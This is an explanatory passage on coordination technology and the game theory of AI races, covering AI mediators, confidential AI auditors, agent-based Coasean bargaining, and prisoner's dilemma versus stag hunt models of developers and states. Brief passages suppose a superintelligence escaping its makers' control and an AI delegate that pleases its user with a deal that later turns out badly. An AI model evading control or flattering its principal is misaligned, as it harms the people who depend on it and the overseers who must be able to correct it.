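- Confidential monitoring: an AI auditor checks whether someone has kept a deal, without revealing that party's secrets.

Automated negotiation tries to deal with the familiar problem that bargainers hide what they want. Suppose A and B have agreed in principle to pause but disagree about the start date and the inspectors. Getting its way on the date is worth 6 to A and 1 to B, while getting its way on the inspectors is worth 2 to A and 5 to B. If they toss a coin over each issue, A gets 4 on average and B gets 3. If A chooses the date and B chooses the inspectors, A gets 6 and B gets 5.

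They might never find that trade. A would have to admit that it cares little about the inspectors, and B could then offer less in return for choosing them. In Forethought's design, the negotiation would go like this:

1. Each developer's AI delegate reads the relevant documents and asks its managers about anything important that remains unclear.
2. Each delegate confides in a neutral mediator, which a trusted third party runs.
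3. The mediator searches for terms that both sides would like and proposes them, without passing on what either side told it.
4. The delegates examine the proposal, consult their managers on important points and ask for changes.
5. The managers receive a proposal they can accept or refuse, along with an explanation of the trade-offs.

B may still guess A's priorities from the proposal, but by then it has an offer it likes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) provides some early support for this use of AI. In that study, AI mediators suggested more trade-offs than human mediators and realised more of the possible joint gains.

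The mediator cannot make everyone honest. A might exaggerate how much the inspectors matter to get more for giving them up. Forethought accepts that any such system will sometimes reward lying unless it gives up many good deals, and aims for a design in which lying rarely helps.

Forethought thinks people can already experiment with automated negotiation in low-stakes settings, such as choosing an office temperature, but that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist today. Nobody has worked out how to make an AI delegate serve its user's deeper interests, either. A delegate that tries to please its user might bring back a deal that sounds good at first but turns out badly a year later.

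### Checking a promise without exposing secrets

If A and B agree to pause, each will want to know that the other has stopped. B could send engineers into A's offices to check, but they would also learn A's trade secrets. Confidential monitoring would let B confirm that A has stopped without learning those secrets.

The developers jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether A has trained any large model since 1 March. The auditor then goes through all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It writes a report that answers the questions and gives its view of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both developers receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes A's data.

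Even an imperfect auditor can make cooperation possible. In the earlier stag hunt, A expects to gain from being careful only if it thinks B is more than 2/3 likely to be careful. Suppose A starts at 50%, and an auditor that is right nine times in ten finds that B is keeping its promise. A's estimate rises to 90%, so it expects 3.6 from care and 2.9 from speed. If the auditor is right only six times in ten, A's estimate rises to 60%. It then expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from speed, so it releases fast.

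In the prisoner's dilemma, A makes the same choice whether or not it trusts B, so an audit would help only if the developers had attached a fine or a conditional promise to the result.

Forethought considers confidential monitoring technically harder than some of its other ideas, because the most useful versions may need to be extremely reliable. A developer trying to cheat could prepare false records for the auditor. One of Forethought's suggested first projects is therefore a system meant to distinguish real environments from counterfeit ones. The more ambitious designs include hardware that proves which program it is running, and perhaps robots that visit offices and interview employees.

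Forethought tentatively suggests a few places where such auditing could start. An auditor might confirm that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only the documents it is entitled to withhold, or that a firm is financially sound enough to invest in. It might also confirm that a manufacturer's goods come from ethical sources without naming the suppliers. Mistakes in these cases would do harm, but far less than a mistake about whether a rival country had stopped training a dangerous model.

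It is also unclear who would pay for the work. Forethought expects businesses to buy cheaper negotiation and arbitration because they would save money. Confidential monitoring may need a large upfront investment, and many of its benefits would go to people who did not pay, so Forethought thinks it needs money from philanthropists and governments. Confidential monitoring is therefore itself a collective good, and someone who blames incentives could say this is why nobody has built it.

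### Bargains among thousands of people

Members of the public usually can't negotiate with each other the way two developers can, but *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could change that. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. Krier thinks governments impose blunt rules largely because such deals have always cost too much to arrange.

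A company might gain 100 from building a data centre whose noise would cost each of 1,000 neighbours 0.08, or 80 in total. The neighbours have a legal right to quiet, so the company needs their consent. If it paid each neighbour 0.09, each would be 0.01 better off and the company would keep 10. But finding each neighbour, explaining the plan and agreeing on terms would cost 0.10 per neighbour. The company would have to spend 100 on negotiations to obtain a joint gain of 20, so it never starts negotiating.

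| Cost of one negotiation | Cost of all 1,000 | Joint gain after negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | −80 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 19 |

The deal becomes worthwhile when each negotiation costs less than 0.01. Krier imagines that everyone will have a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail, including how much they mind noise and at what times. The company's agent could get an answer from each neighbour's agent almost at once. At 0.001 per negotiation, the company would pay 90 in compensation and 1 for the negotiations, and keep 9. Everyone would gain without any change in preferences or action by a regulator.

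In one of Krier's examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. In another, the family of a child with asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to use their street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the way.

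Even if negotiation were easy, one of the 1,000 neighbours could still demand 5 for her consent, because the deal can't go ahead without her. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to address this. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that members will be honest, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and would not raise their payment.

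Whether that is right depends on how the software sets the price. If everyone has to consent, the payment must be at least as high as the most any member asks for. A member who would accept 0.08 could then claim 0.095 and raise everyone's payment to that amount. The company would still go ahead, paying 95 in compensation and 1 for the talks, so the member would gain by lying. Members have less reason to lie if no single member can set the price, but then the club may have to outvote a few people who really do mind the noise more.

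Krier also suggests charging people a regular fee proportional to the price they claim. With a 5% fee, a neighbour who demanded 5 would pay 0.25, about three times what the noise would cost her.

The bargain also depends on who holds the right at the start. If the company had a legal right to make noise, the neighbours would offer at most 80 to prevent it, and the company would not accept less than 100. The company would build the data centre in either case, but the neighbours would lose 80 between them instead of gaining 10. Krier leaves these starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also wants public support to give poor people capable agents, and some community decisions to be made by equal votes rather than payments.

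Krier sets firm limits on his proposal. He writes that someone who plans to release a deadly pathogen is not a party to bargain with, and that only the state can stop that person. Courts would also have to enforce the agents' contracts. In some situations, making bargaining easier would achieve nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI, and each company gains by automating no matter what the others do, even when negotiation is free.

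### What happens when bargaining costs almost nothing

Ordinary markets would also change. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people online. An agent can compare thousands of options and bargain with many sellers at once. Because its time is less scarce than a person's, it can also start early and be patient, for instance by negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

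The economists think the most important change may be that agents make better mechanisms practical. One example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market that used it, every job seeker would start by applying to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it was keeping for a new applicant it prefers. The process ends when nobody has another application to make.

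At that point, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Job seekers also can't do better by lying about their preferences, so the mechanism is incentive compatible for them. But it needs a full ranking from everyone, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An agent might produce the ranking from a person's description of what they want.

Other effects would make markets work worse. If a good job application takes three hours to write, an employer might receive 40, mostly from people who want the job. If an agent can write one in seconds, the employer might receive 4,000 and learn nothing from them about who is keen. Shahidi and colleagues call this flood of applications congestion, and point out that an action can lose its value as a signal once it takes little effort. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare to confuse the agents.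 Large platforms could supply agents that steer users towards whatever earns the platform the most profit.

Fake identities are another danger. In the data centre example, if someone registered 200 imaginary neighbours, the company would owe 1,200 payments of 0.09, or 108 in all. That is more than the project is worth, so a deal that would have helped 1,000 real people would fall through.

Possible remedies include charging for each post or each visit by an agent, and confirming that each account belongs to a unique person, for example by scanning irises. These measures restore some of the cost that agents removed, so the best cost of bargaining is sometimes above zero. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. They focus on digital markets, and congestion and fake identities would matter less in talks between a few developers that know each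 other.

### Cartels and coups

Companies that want to fix prices face a similar problem to companies that want to pause AI development. Each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and none can see whether the others are keeping it. A tool that helps rivals trust each other could therefore also help them collude at everyone else's expense. Forethought acknowledges that its tools, especially the confidential ones, could help with price-fixing, organised crime and plots to seize power. Dafoe and colleagues' agenda also lists exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of better cooperation.

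Even a well-meant agreement to slow AI down could have this effect. Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but commented that many proposals for a pause would centralise control of AI in a few hands. He signed because he thinks people are more likely to design a mechanism that avoids this if they start before a crisis.

Forethought replies that the benefits probably outweigh the harms if people choose carefully which tools to build. Better coordination could help countries avoid wars and help the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. The arithmetic of bargaining gives this some support. Three companies negotiating in pairs need only three negotiations, so cutting the cost of each from 0.10 to 0.001 saves them about 0.3 in total. The same cut saves 99 in the data centre example. Large groups have more to gain from cheaper negotiation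 because small groups could already afford it.

But conspirators fear that one of them will cheat or inform on the others, and this fear, rather than cost, may be what holds them back. A confidential auditor could reduce their fear of being cheated.

Forethought also expects someone to build these tools anyway, because they will be so useful. Careful people who start early could influence which versions appear, how seriously their makers take the risks and how soon everyone has access. The argument is reasonable, although AI developers can use the same one to justify staying in a race they dislike. The argument depends on careful builders having real influence on what others build, which nobody has yet shown.

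Some of the tools are harder to misuse. Forethought gives the example of open facilitation, in which everyone can see how the group reached its decision. Another is software that looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules, if it is widely available, because people who want to close a loophole can then find it as easily as those who want to exploit it. Forethought says it is not yet sure which versions of its tools are best and asks for more research.

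One way to distinguish a pause from a cartel would be to publish the terms of every agreement and the auditor's verdict, keeping only the underlying data secret. Two developers could announce a 60-day pause without revealing how they train their models, but price-fixers who announced their prices would invite prosecution. Someone would have to enforce this rule, since conspirators would otherwise use an auditor in private. A pause between distrustful rivals would rely most on confidential monitoring, which is among the hardest of Forethought's tools to build and also among the easiest to abuse.

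## Whether AI developers and states face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

An auditor can help two rivals pause only if each would choose to pause once it trusted the other to do the same. That depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. With the same prize at stake, two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the danger is small and in a stag hunt if they think it is large.

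Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race to build a very powerful AI or hold back. The AI is worth 100. If both hold back, they build it safely and get 50 each. If either races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and makes each developer lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that races alone gets the full 100, and two that race get 50 each on average.

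| | A's expected payoff | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races alone | 100 − 200*q* | 80 | 20 |
| A restrains itself alone | −100*q* | −10 | −40 |
| Both race | 50 − 150*q* | 35 | −10 |

When *q* is 0.1, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (80 against 50) or races (35 against −10), so both developers race and end up with 35. When *q* is 0.4, they face a stag hunt. A does better by restraining itself if B does too (50 against 20), but by racing if B races (−10 against −40). Restraint is A's better choice if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to restrain itself. The game changes at *q* = 0.25, where racing alone is worth 50, the same as mutual restraint.

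Above that point, A needs less trust in B as the danger rises. Restraint is A's better choice if the probability that B will show restraint is above (1 − *q*)/(3*q*), which is 78% when *q* is 0.3 and 33% when *q* is 0.5. Developers who think racing is more dangerous can therefore accept a less reliable auditor.

The size of the catastrophe matters as well as its probability. If each developer loses *D* in a catastrophe instead of 100, the game becomes a stag hunt at *q* = 50/(100 + *D*), which is 10% when *D* is 400 and 5% when *D* is 900. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, sets the catastrophic risk from racing at 15%. At that risk, the model above is a stag hunt only if *D* is more than 233.

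Fudenberg and Koh find a similar switch. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first.

### States that put survival first

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to people who want America to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments are rational, know this and care above all about survival.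 Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should want to avoid a race.

If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack or sabotage a rival's project before it was finished. The rival could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to conceal. If the rival failed to keep its research secret, the other country could steal the work and keep up. Even if the research stayed secret, the other country might see war as the only way to stop the project.

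A country that avoided a war might still lose control of the AI it had built. For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave its makers little time to learn to control it. A system that could defeat every other country's army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

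Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would hold back if it believed the other would. But they also show how a government that cares only about survival might race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, so they will build it because that is the smaller risk. If they put China's chance at 5%, they will hold back.

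Verification could give each country confidence that the others are also holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would not have to be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They think countries could detect each other's AI data centres from outside, although this would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites. They consider a lack of political will a greater barrier than technology.

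The argument is strongest for a government that puts survival first. In the model with *q*, that means a very large *D*. If *D* is 9,900, the switch comes at a risk of only 0.5%. But a government might care a great deal about winning for other reasons, such as wealth or prestige, or it might think its engineers have the danger under control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their reasoning shows that the risk is higher if superintelligence is decisive, but a government could accept that and still think the risk is tiny.

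### A race that could be either game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the question open, despite their title. They work at RAND, a US research organisation, and their model has two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. It uses these quantities:

- *W* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
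- *L* is the payoff to the other country.
- *x* is a baseline country's chance of being first if its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*), but it loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, when *W* is 100, *L* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 20.

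If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so it gains 16 by accelerating too. It therefore needs some assurance about its rival even in the stag hunt. But under the formula, the countries could get out of the prisoner's dilemma if they came to see acceleration as more dangerous, if the loser received more of the benefits, or if engineers brought *x* closer to one half by finding precautions that hardly slow a project down.

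Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. A country can then threaten to accelerate in every later round if its rival accelerates once. Suppose that *c* is 10 in the example above, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, suppose ordinary AI products earn each country 2 if both are careful and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the threat is enough to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 80%, the threat fails, because a country that cheats will probably have AGI before its rival can respond. Countries that believe AGI is close could therefore break promises they would have kept when it seemed far away.

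This analysis assumes that the two countries agree on every number in the model. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the model's limitations. They also treat AGI as certain to arrive and assume that one country accelerating does as much harm as both accelerating. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, a country would have more reason to hold back even while its rival raced.

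### When the other side is already racing

Tan is more pessimistic and thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In his model, one of two players will deploy AGI first, and each has to decide whether to let the other do it. Suppose AGI is 80% likely to be safe. The player that deploys it spends 8 either way and gains 20 if it is safe, but both players lose 100 if it isn't. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 16 − 20 − 8, or −12, while letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −20. So each player prefers to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did.

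With these numbers, a player will deploy AGI to preempt its rival if the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the suicide region. If the loss from the catastrophe is 200, the region widens to between 10 and 60.

Tan says his result differs from Abraham and colleagues' because the countries in their model can still choose whether to start a race, while his players are already in one. But each player in a stag hunt also does best by racing if the other races. We would therefore expect Tan's result in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt once trust has failed, and we can't tell from it whether the players would stop if they could rely on each other. His pessimism about voluntary agreements is justified only if an agreement cannot change what each side expects the other to do.

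He would rather change the payoffs. He proposes making developers put up money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. He also proposes sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would raise from 10 to 50 the point at which players rush to deploy. Sharing the prize would also lower the gain from accelerating in Abraham and colleagues' formula, so it could be useful whichever of them is right about the race.

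### When the players disagree about the danger

Now suppose A thinks *q* is 0.1 and B thinks it is 0.4. A will race whatever B does. B would restrain itself if A did, but it knows that A won't, so it races too and expects −10. An auditor can't help, because B is already right about what A will do. If the auditor told A that B was holding back, A would still race, and would expect 80 instead of 35.

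This suggests a third diagnosis, that the main barrier is disagreement about the risk. Better payoffs or better tools might be enough for people who see the same danger. But if one side thinks the danger is slight, it will see little reason to accept a fine for racing, and a mediator may not find terms both sides like.

Disagreement alone doesn't stop A and B from making an enforceable agreement, as long as restraint costs nothing. A fine of more than 30 would make A restrain itself when B does, without changing A's mind about the risk. A would vote for such a fine if it also bound B, because A expects 50 from mutual restraint and 35 from a race.

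Waiting usually leaves developers with less. Suppose it lowers each one's share from 50 to 40. A developer that puts *q* at 10% still prefers mutual restraint to a race, by 40 to 35. But if developer A puts it at 5%, it expects 42.5 from a race and will refuse a treaty even if enforcement is perfect and free. If B still puts *q* at 40%, it could pay A 10 to sign, and both would expect to gain. A good mediator might propose this. But B would have to pay A because A is more optimistic, and a government might find it hard to explain to voters why it was paying a rival power to be careful.

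Developers can also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In Tan's example, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and A thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe but B's only 70%. A expects to lose 30 if B deploys. If A deploys first, it expects to lose 28, made up of 20 from the risk of catastrophe and 8 in costs. A will therefore deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who are most afraid of AGI may be in the greatest hurry to build it. B may also believe that its own AGI is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

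Tan sees this motive in Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified building powerful AI partly as better than leaving it to someone worse. His reading is plausible, but a company that only wanted profits would have good reason to say the same thing.

Tan (2025) collected differing estimates of the risk in *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of his paper. Amodei and Musk both put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. In a broad survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In the model with *q*, if a catastrophe means a loss of 400, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. By these estimates, Amodei and Musk would be in a stag hunt, while the median researcher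 would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The estimates have serious limits as evidence. They date from 2023 and 2024, they describe different events, and they cover all the danger from AI, whereas *q* is only the danger that racing adds. Someone could think AI very risky but doubt that going slower would make it safer.

More recent statements show disagreement about what to do, but they rarely include a probability. Abraham and colleagues cite two from inside Google. In 2025 co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, while Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned that society was not ready for AGI. The White House called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. In 2026 David Sacks opposed the slower pace that Amodei and the New York lawmakers wanted, and even the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed about its merits.

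Some of this disagreement may have little to do with the risk of catastrophe, since Sacks could agree with Amodei about the danger and still distrust his remedy. People who blame incentives can also reply that interests shape beliefs, because it is easier to think a technology is safe if one is getting rich from it. If so, changing the payoffs might also change people's minds. But some of the highest estimates of the risk come from people who run AI companies, so financial interest can't be the whole explanation.

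### Whether more information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model of an AI race, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own capabilities and those of their rivals. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the problem is disagreement or distrust, which more information ought to reduce.

An example with two teams shows why. The highest possible capability is 1, and losing is as bad as a disaster. As before, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows how capable either is. If both know that one team is ahead by 0.1, the weaker team abandons safety altogether because it has nothing to lose. To stay ahead, the stronger team can maintain a safety level of only about 0.1, so the risk is 90%. With a lead of 0.8, it could maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would be 20%. The average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%.

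The effect depends on how much skill matters and how much the teams mind losing. Working through the model for two teams gives these risks:

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. But it is hard to imagine a real developer that knows nothing about its own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. In the bottom row, learning about the rival makes the race safer.

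*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains when this happens. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance plays no part once the teams have chosen. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make the outcome partly random, and use a parameter called decisiveness to measure how much a small lead improves a country's chances of winning. A country ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 20.

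When two countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut back sharply on safety if they are close. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, where luck counts for little and even a tiny lead is worth a lot. In other races the first effect is stronger, and it is safer for capabilities to be public than for each country to know only its own. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public capabilities applies mainly to highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such races are most likely when a new technology improves on an existing one, and less likely when nobody knows which approach will work.

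The main historical example is the atomic bomb. American scientists put speed before safety partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Knowing how little progress Germany had made might have removed much of the reason to hurry.

Tan expects monitoring of AI projects to encourage caution early on and recklessness later. At first, inspectors could show the leading country that its rival was years away from AGI, and it could then take the time to be careful. Later, they might show the weaker country that its rival was about to succeed, and it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the weaker country has less to fear from losing.

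These results concern information about rivals' capabilities, whereas in a stag hunt each side needs evidence of what the other is actually doing. But it may be difficult to provide that evidence without also revealing capabilities, because inspectors who check whether a country has paused will probably learn how advanced its AI is.

Developers could also learn more about *q*. A serious accident might convince everyone that *q* is 0.4 rather than 0.1. That would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although each side would still need to know that the other had reached the same conclusion. Tan doubts that such an accident would slow the race and expects it to speed the race up if each player thinks its own AI is safer. His conclusion again assumes that the rival will race regardless.

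Good news about safety could lead developers to race and leave them worse off. Suppose two developers who put *q* at 0.4 are both holding back, and new research leads them to lower that estimate to 0.1. Each now gains by racing, so both do. Their payoffs fall from a safe 50 each to an expected 35, and they take on a 10% chance of catastrophe.

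## Whether easier bargaining can overcome bad incentives

A developer that fears a catastrophe might pay a less worried rival to hold back. If easy bargaining always led to such deals, better coordination tools would fix bad incentives too. This idea goes back to Ronald Coase, whose argument Krier applies to AI agents. Later economists found two gaps in the argument: people hide what a deal is worth to them, and they stay out of negotiations in the hope that others will pay.

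### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagines a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. Two steers do $3 of damage a year and three do $6, so the third adds $3. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he pays that $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps a third.

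The third steer therefore costs him $3 under either law. If it would earn him $2, he keeps two steers, and if it would earn him $4, he keeps three. The law affects who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd. Coase argues more generally that when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, one in which their combined gain is as large as possible.

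Coase also thought it misleading to ask only how to restrain whoever causes harm, because the restraint is harmful too. Keeping fewer cattle, for example, means producing less meat. A pause in AI development might prevent accidents, but it would also delay any benefits of the next model. Coase wrote that we cannot know the right answer without knowing the value of what we gain and what we give up.

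Economists still disagree about how much follows from this. Medema (2020) notes in a survey that some accept versions of the Coase theorem that others consider demonstrably false. One condition, that bargains can be enforced, matters a great deal for AI. If the cattle-raiser takes the farmer's money and buys a third steer anyway, the farmer can take him to court, but two rival states have no such court.

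### Hiding what a deal is worth

In Coase's example, both neighbours know how much damage the cattle do. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves.

Suppose developer A owns a patent on a safety technique and developer B wants to buy it. The patent's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's value. A sale is worthwhile whenever the patent is worth more to B than to A. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the joint gain would average 1/6, counting the cases with no sale as 0.

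Now suppose each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if B's price is at least as high as A's. B can pay less by bidding below what the patent is worth to it, and A can get more by asking for more. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, A asks for two thirds of its own value for the patent plus 1/4, and B offers two thirds of its own value plus 1/12. If the patent is worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B, A asks for 0.45 and B offers about 0.42. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have benefited both.

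With these strategies, a sale happens only if B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4. A positive gap of *d* between the two values has a probability density of 1 − *d*. Integrating *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1 gives the possible gain, 1/6. Integrating it from 1/4 to 1 gives the gain A and B actually get, 9/64, which is about 84% of the possible gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure can do better unless someone else puts in money. Their proof covers a trusted mediator who hears both sides in confidence, as in Forethought's design. It also covers every form of haggling, because a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then carry out the result they would have reached by haggling. In this example, even the most skilful AI negotiator could not exceed 84%.

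Getting honest answers from both sides costs money. A mediator could do it by charging B exactly what the patent is worth to A, and paying A exactly what it is worth to B. Neither could then improve its own price by lying. But if the patent is worth 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B, B pays 0.3 and A receives 0.6, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.3. That subsidy always equals the whole gain from the sale, so it averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would bring about every worthwhile sale.

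A mediator that tried to maximise its own profit would do much worse. It would arrange a sale only if B's value exceeded A's by at least 1/2, which would achieve half of the possible gain. People who want AI mediators to spread should therefore care who owns them.

People on both sides of the argument about AI can cite the 84% figure. To someone who blames missing tools, capturing 84% of the possible gain is a good result, especially for parties who would otherwise never have negotiated. The sales that fall through are also the least valuable, making up 44% of all worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain.

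Someone who blames incentives will point out that the missing 16% doesn't shrink as negotiation gets easier, because A and B lose it by trying to get a better price. The best negotiation also does only a little better than a simple rule. If A and B could trade only at a fixed price of 1/2, they would still get 75% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median value is below the buyer's, they can get at least half of the possible gain despite their private information.

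If A and B had full information, they would make every worthwhile sale, so by that test they are missing a coordination tool. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) likewise treats this kind of private information as a fundamental transaction cost. But the information is missing because A and B each profit from hiding it. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that nobody can prove what an item is worth to a trader, so the most useful tool here would be an auditor that could examine B's records and prove what the patent was worth to B, although B might well refuse to let the auditor in.

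Even when bargaining is free, the starting ownership rights can also affect whether the outcome is efficient. Suppose A and B each own half of the patent, and whoever reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that reported value. A seller wants to overstate the value and a buyer wants to understate it, but neither developer knows which it will be. The two temptations cancel out, so both report honestly and the patent always goes to whoever values it more. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, finds that bargaining over public goods also depends closely on who holds which rights.

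Private information is usually a bigger obstacle in a large group. If 10,000 people each say what a public good is worth to them and pay accordingly, one person's answer hardly affects whether they get it, so each has a strong reason to understate its value. Under fairly mild conditions, the chance that such a group will fund the good voluntarily falls towards zero as the group grows.

### Staying away from the table

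A and B both took part in the negotiation. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that if agreements are voluntary, people can also decline to take part. In their two-stage model, people first decide whether to join, and then those who joined bargain without any obstacles.

For example, suppose a scheme to monitor dangerous AI projects costs 25 and is worth 10 to each of ten developers, whether or not they pay for it. They all know these figures. The developers that join will split the cost equally, and will go ahead only if the scheme is worth enough to them as a group to cover it. If two joined, they would not go ahead, because they would pay 25 for something worth 20 to them. If three joined, they would go ahead, and each would pay 8.33 and come out 1.67 ahead. The seven that stayed out would each come out 10 ahead.

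If exactly three join, no developer wants to change its choice. The scheme would collapse if one of the three left, and a fourth member would have to pay 6.25 for something it already gets for free. This outcome is efficient because the scheme goes ahead. But every developer would rather be one of the seven that stay out, and the game doesn't determine which three pay.

Suppose, then, that each joins with the same probability, *p*. In equilibrium, joining and staying away must be equally good. Joining gains a developer 1.67 if exactly two of the other nine join, because it makes the scheme possible. If more of them join, it just costs the developer its share, which is 6.25 with three others, 5 with four, and so on. If P(*k*) is the probability that *k* of the other nine join, *p* has to satisfy this equation:

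1.67 × P(2) = 6.25 × P(3) + 5 × P(4) + …

The solution is a *p* of about 0.092, which gives these results:

| Developers that join | Probability | Gain to each member | Gain to each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 38.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 5.7% | 1.67 or more | 10 |

The scheme goes ahead about 6% of the time, even though it is worth four times its cost. Each developer gains about 0.4 on average, compared with 7.5 if all ten had joined.

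This is weaker evidence for the incentive diagnosis than it looks, even though the developers know everything and bargaining is free, because the 6% depends on the developers choosing separately. If they could talk beforehand, they could draw lots to choose the three that pay. None of the three would have a reason to back out, because the scheme would then collapse. A lottery is a coordination tool, and here it would work without enforcement. It would be less reliable if a developer that lost the draw could refuse to pay and expect the others to hold another draw.

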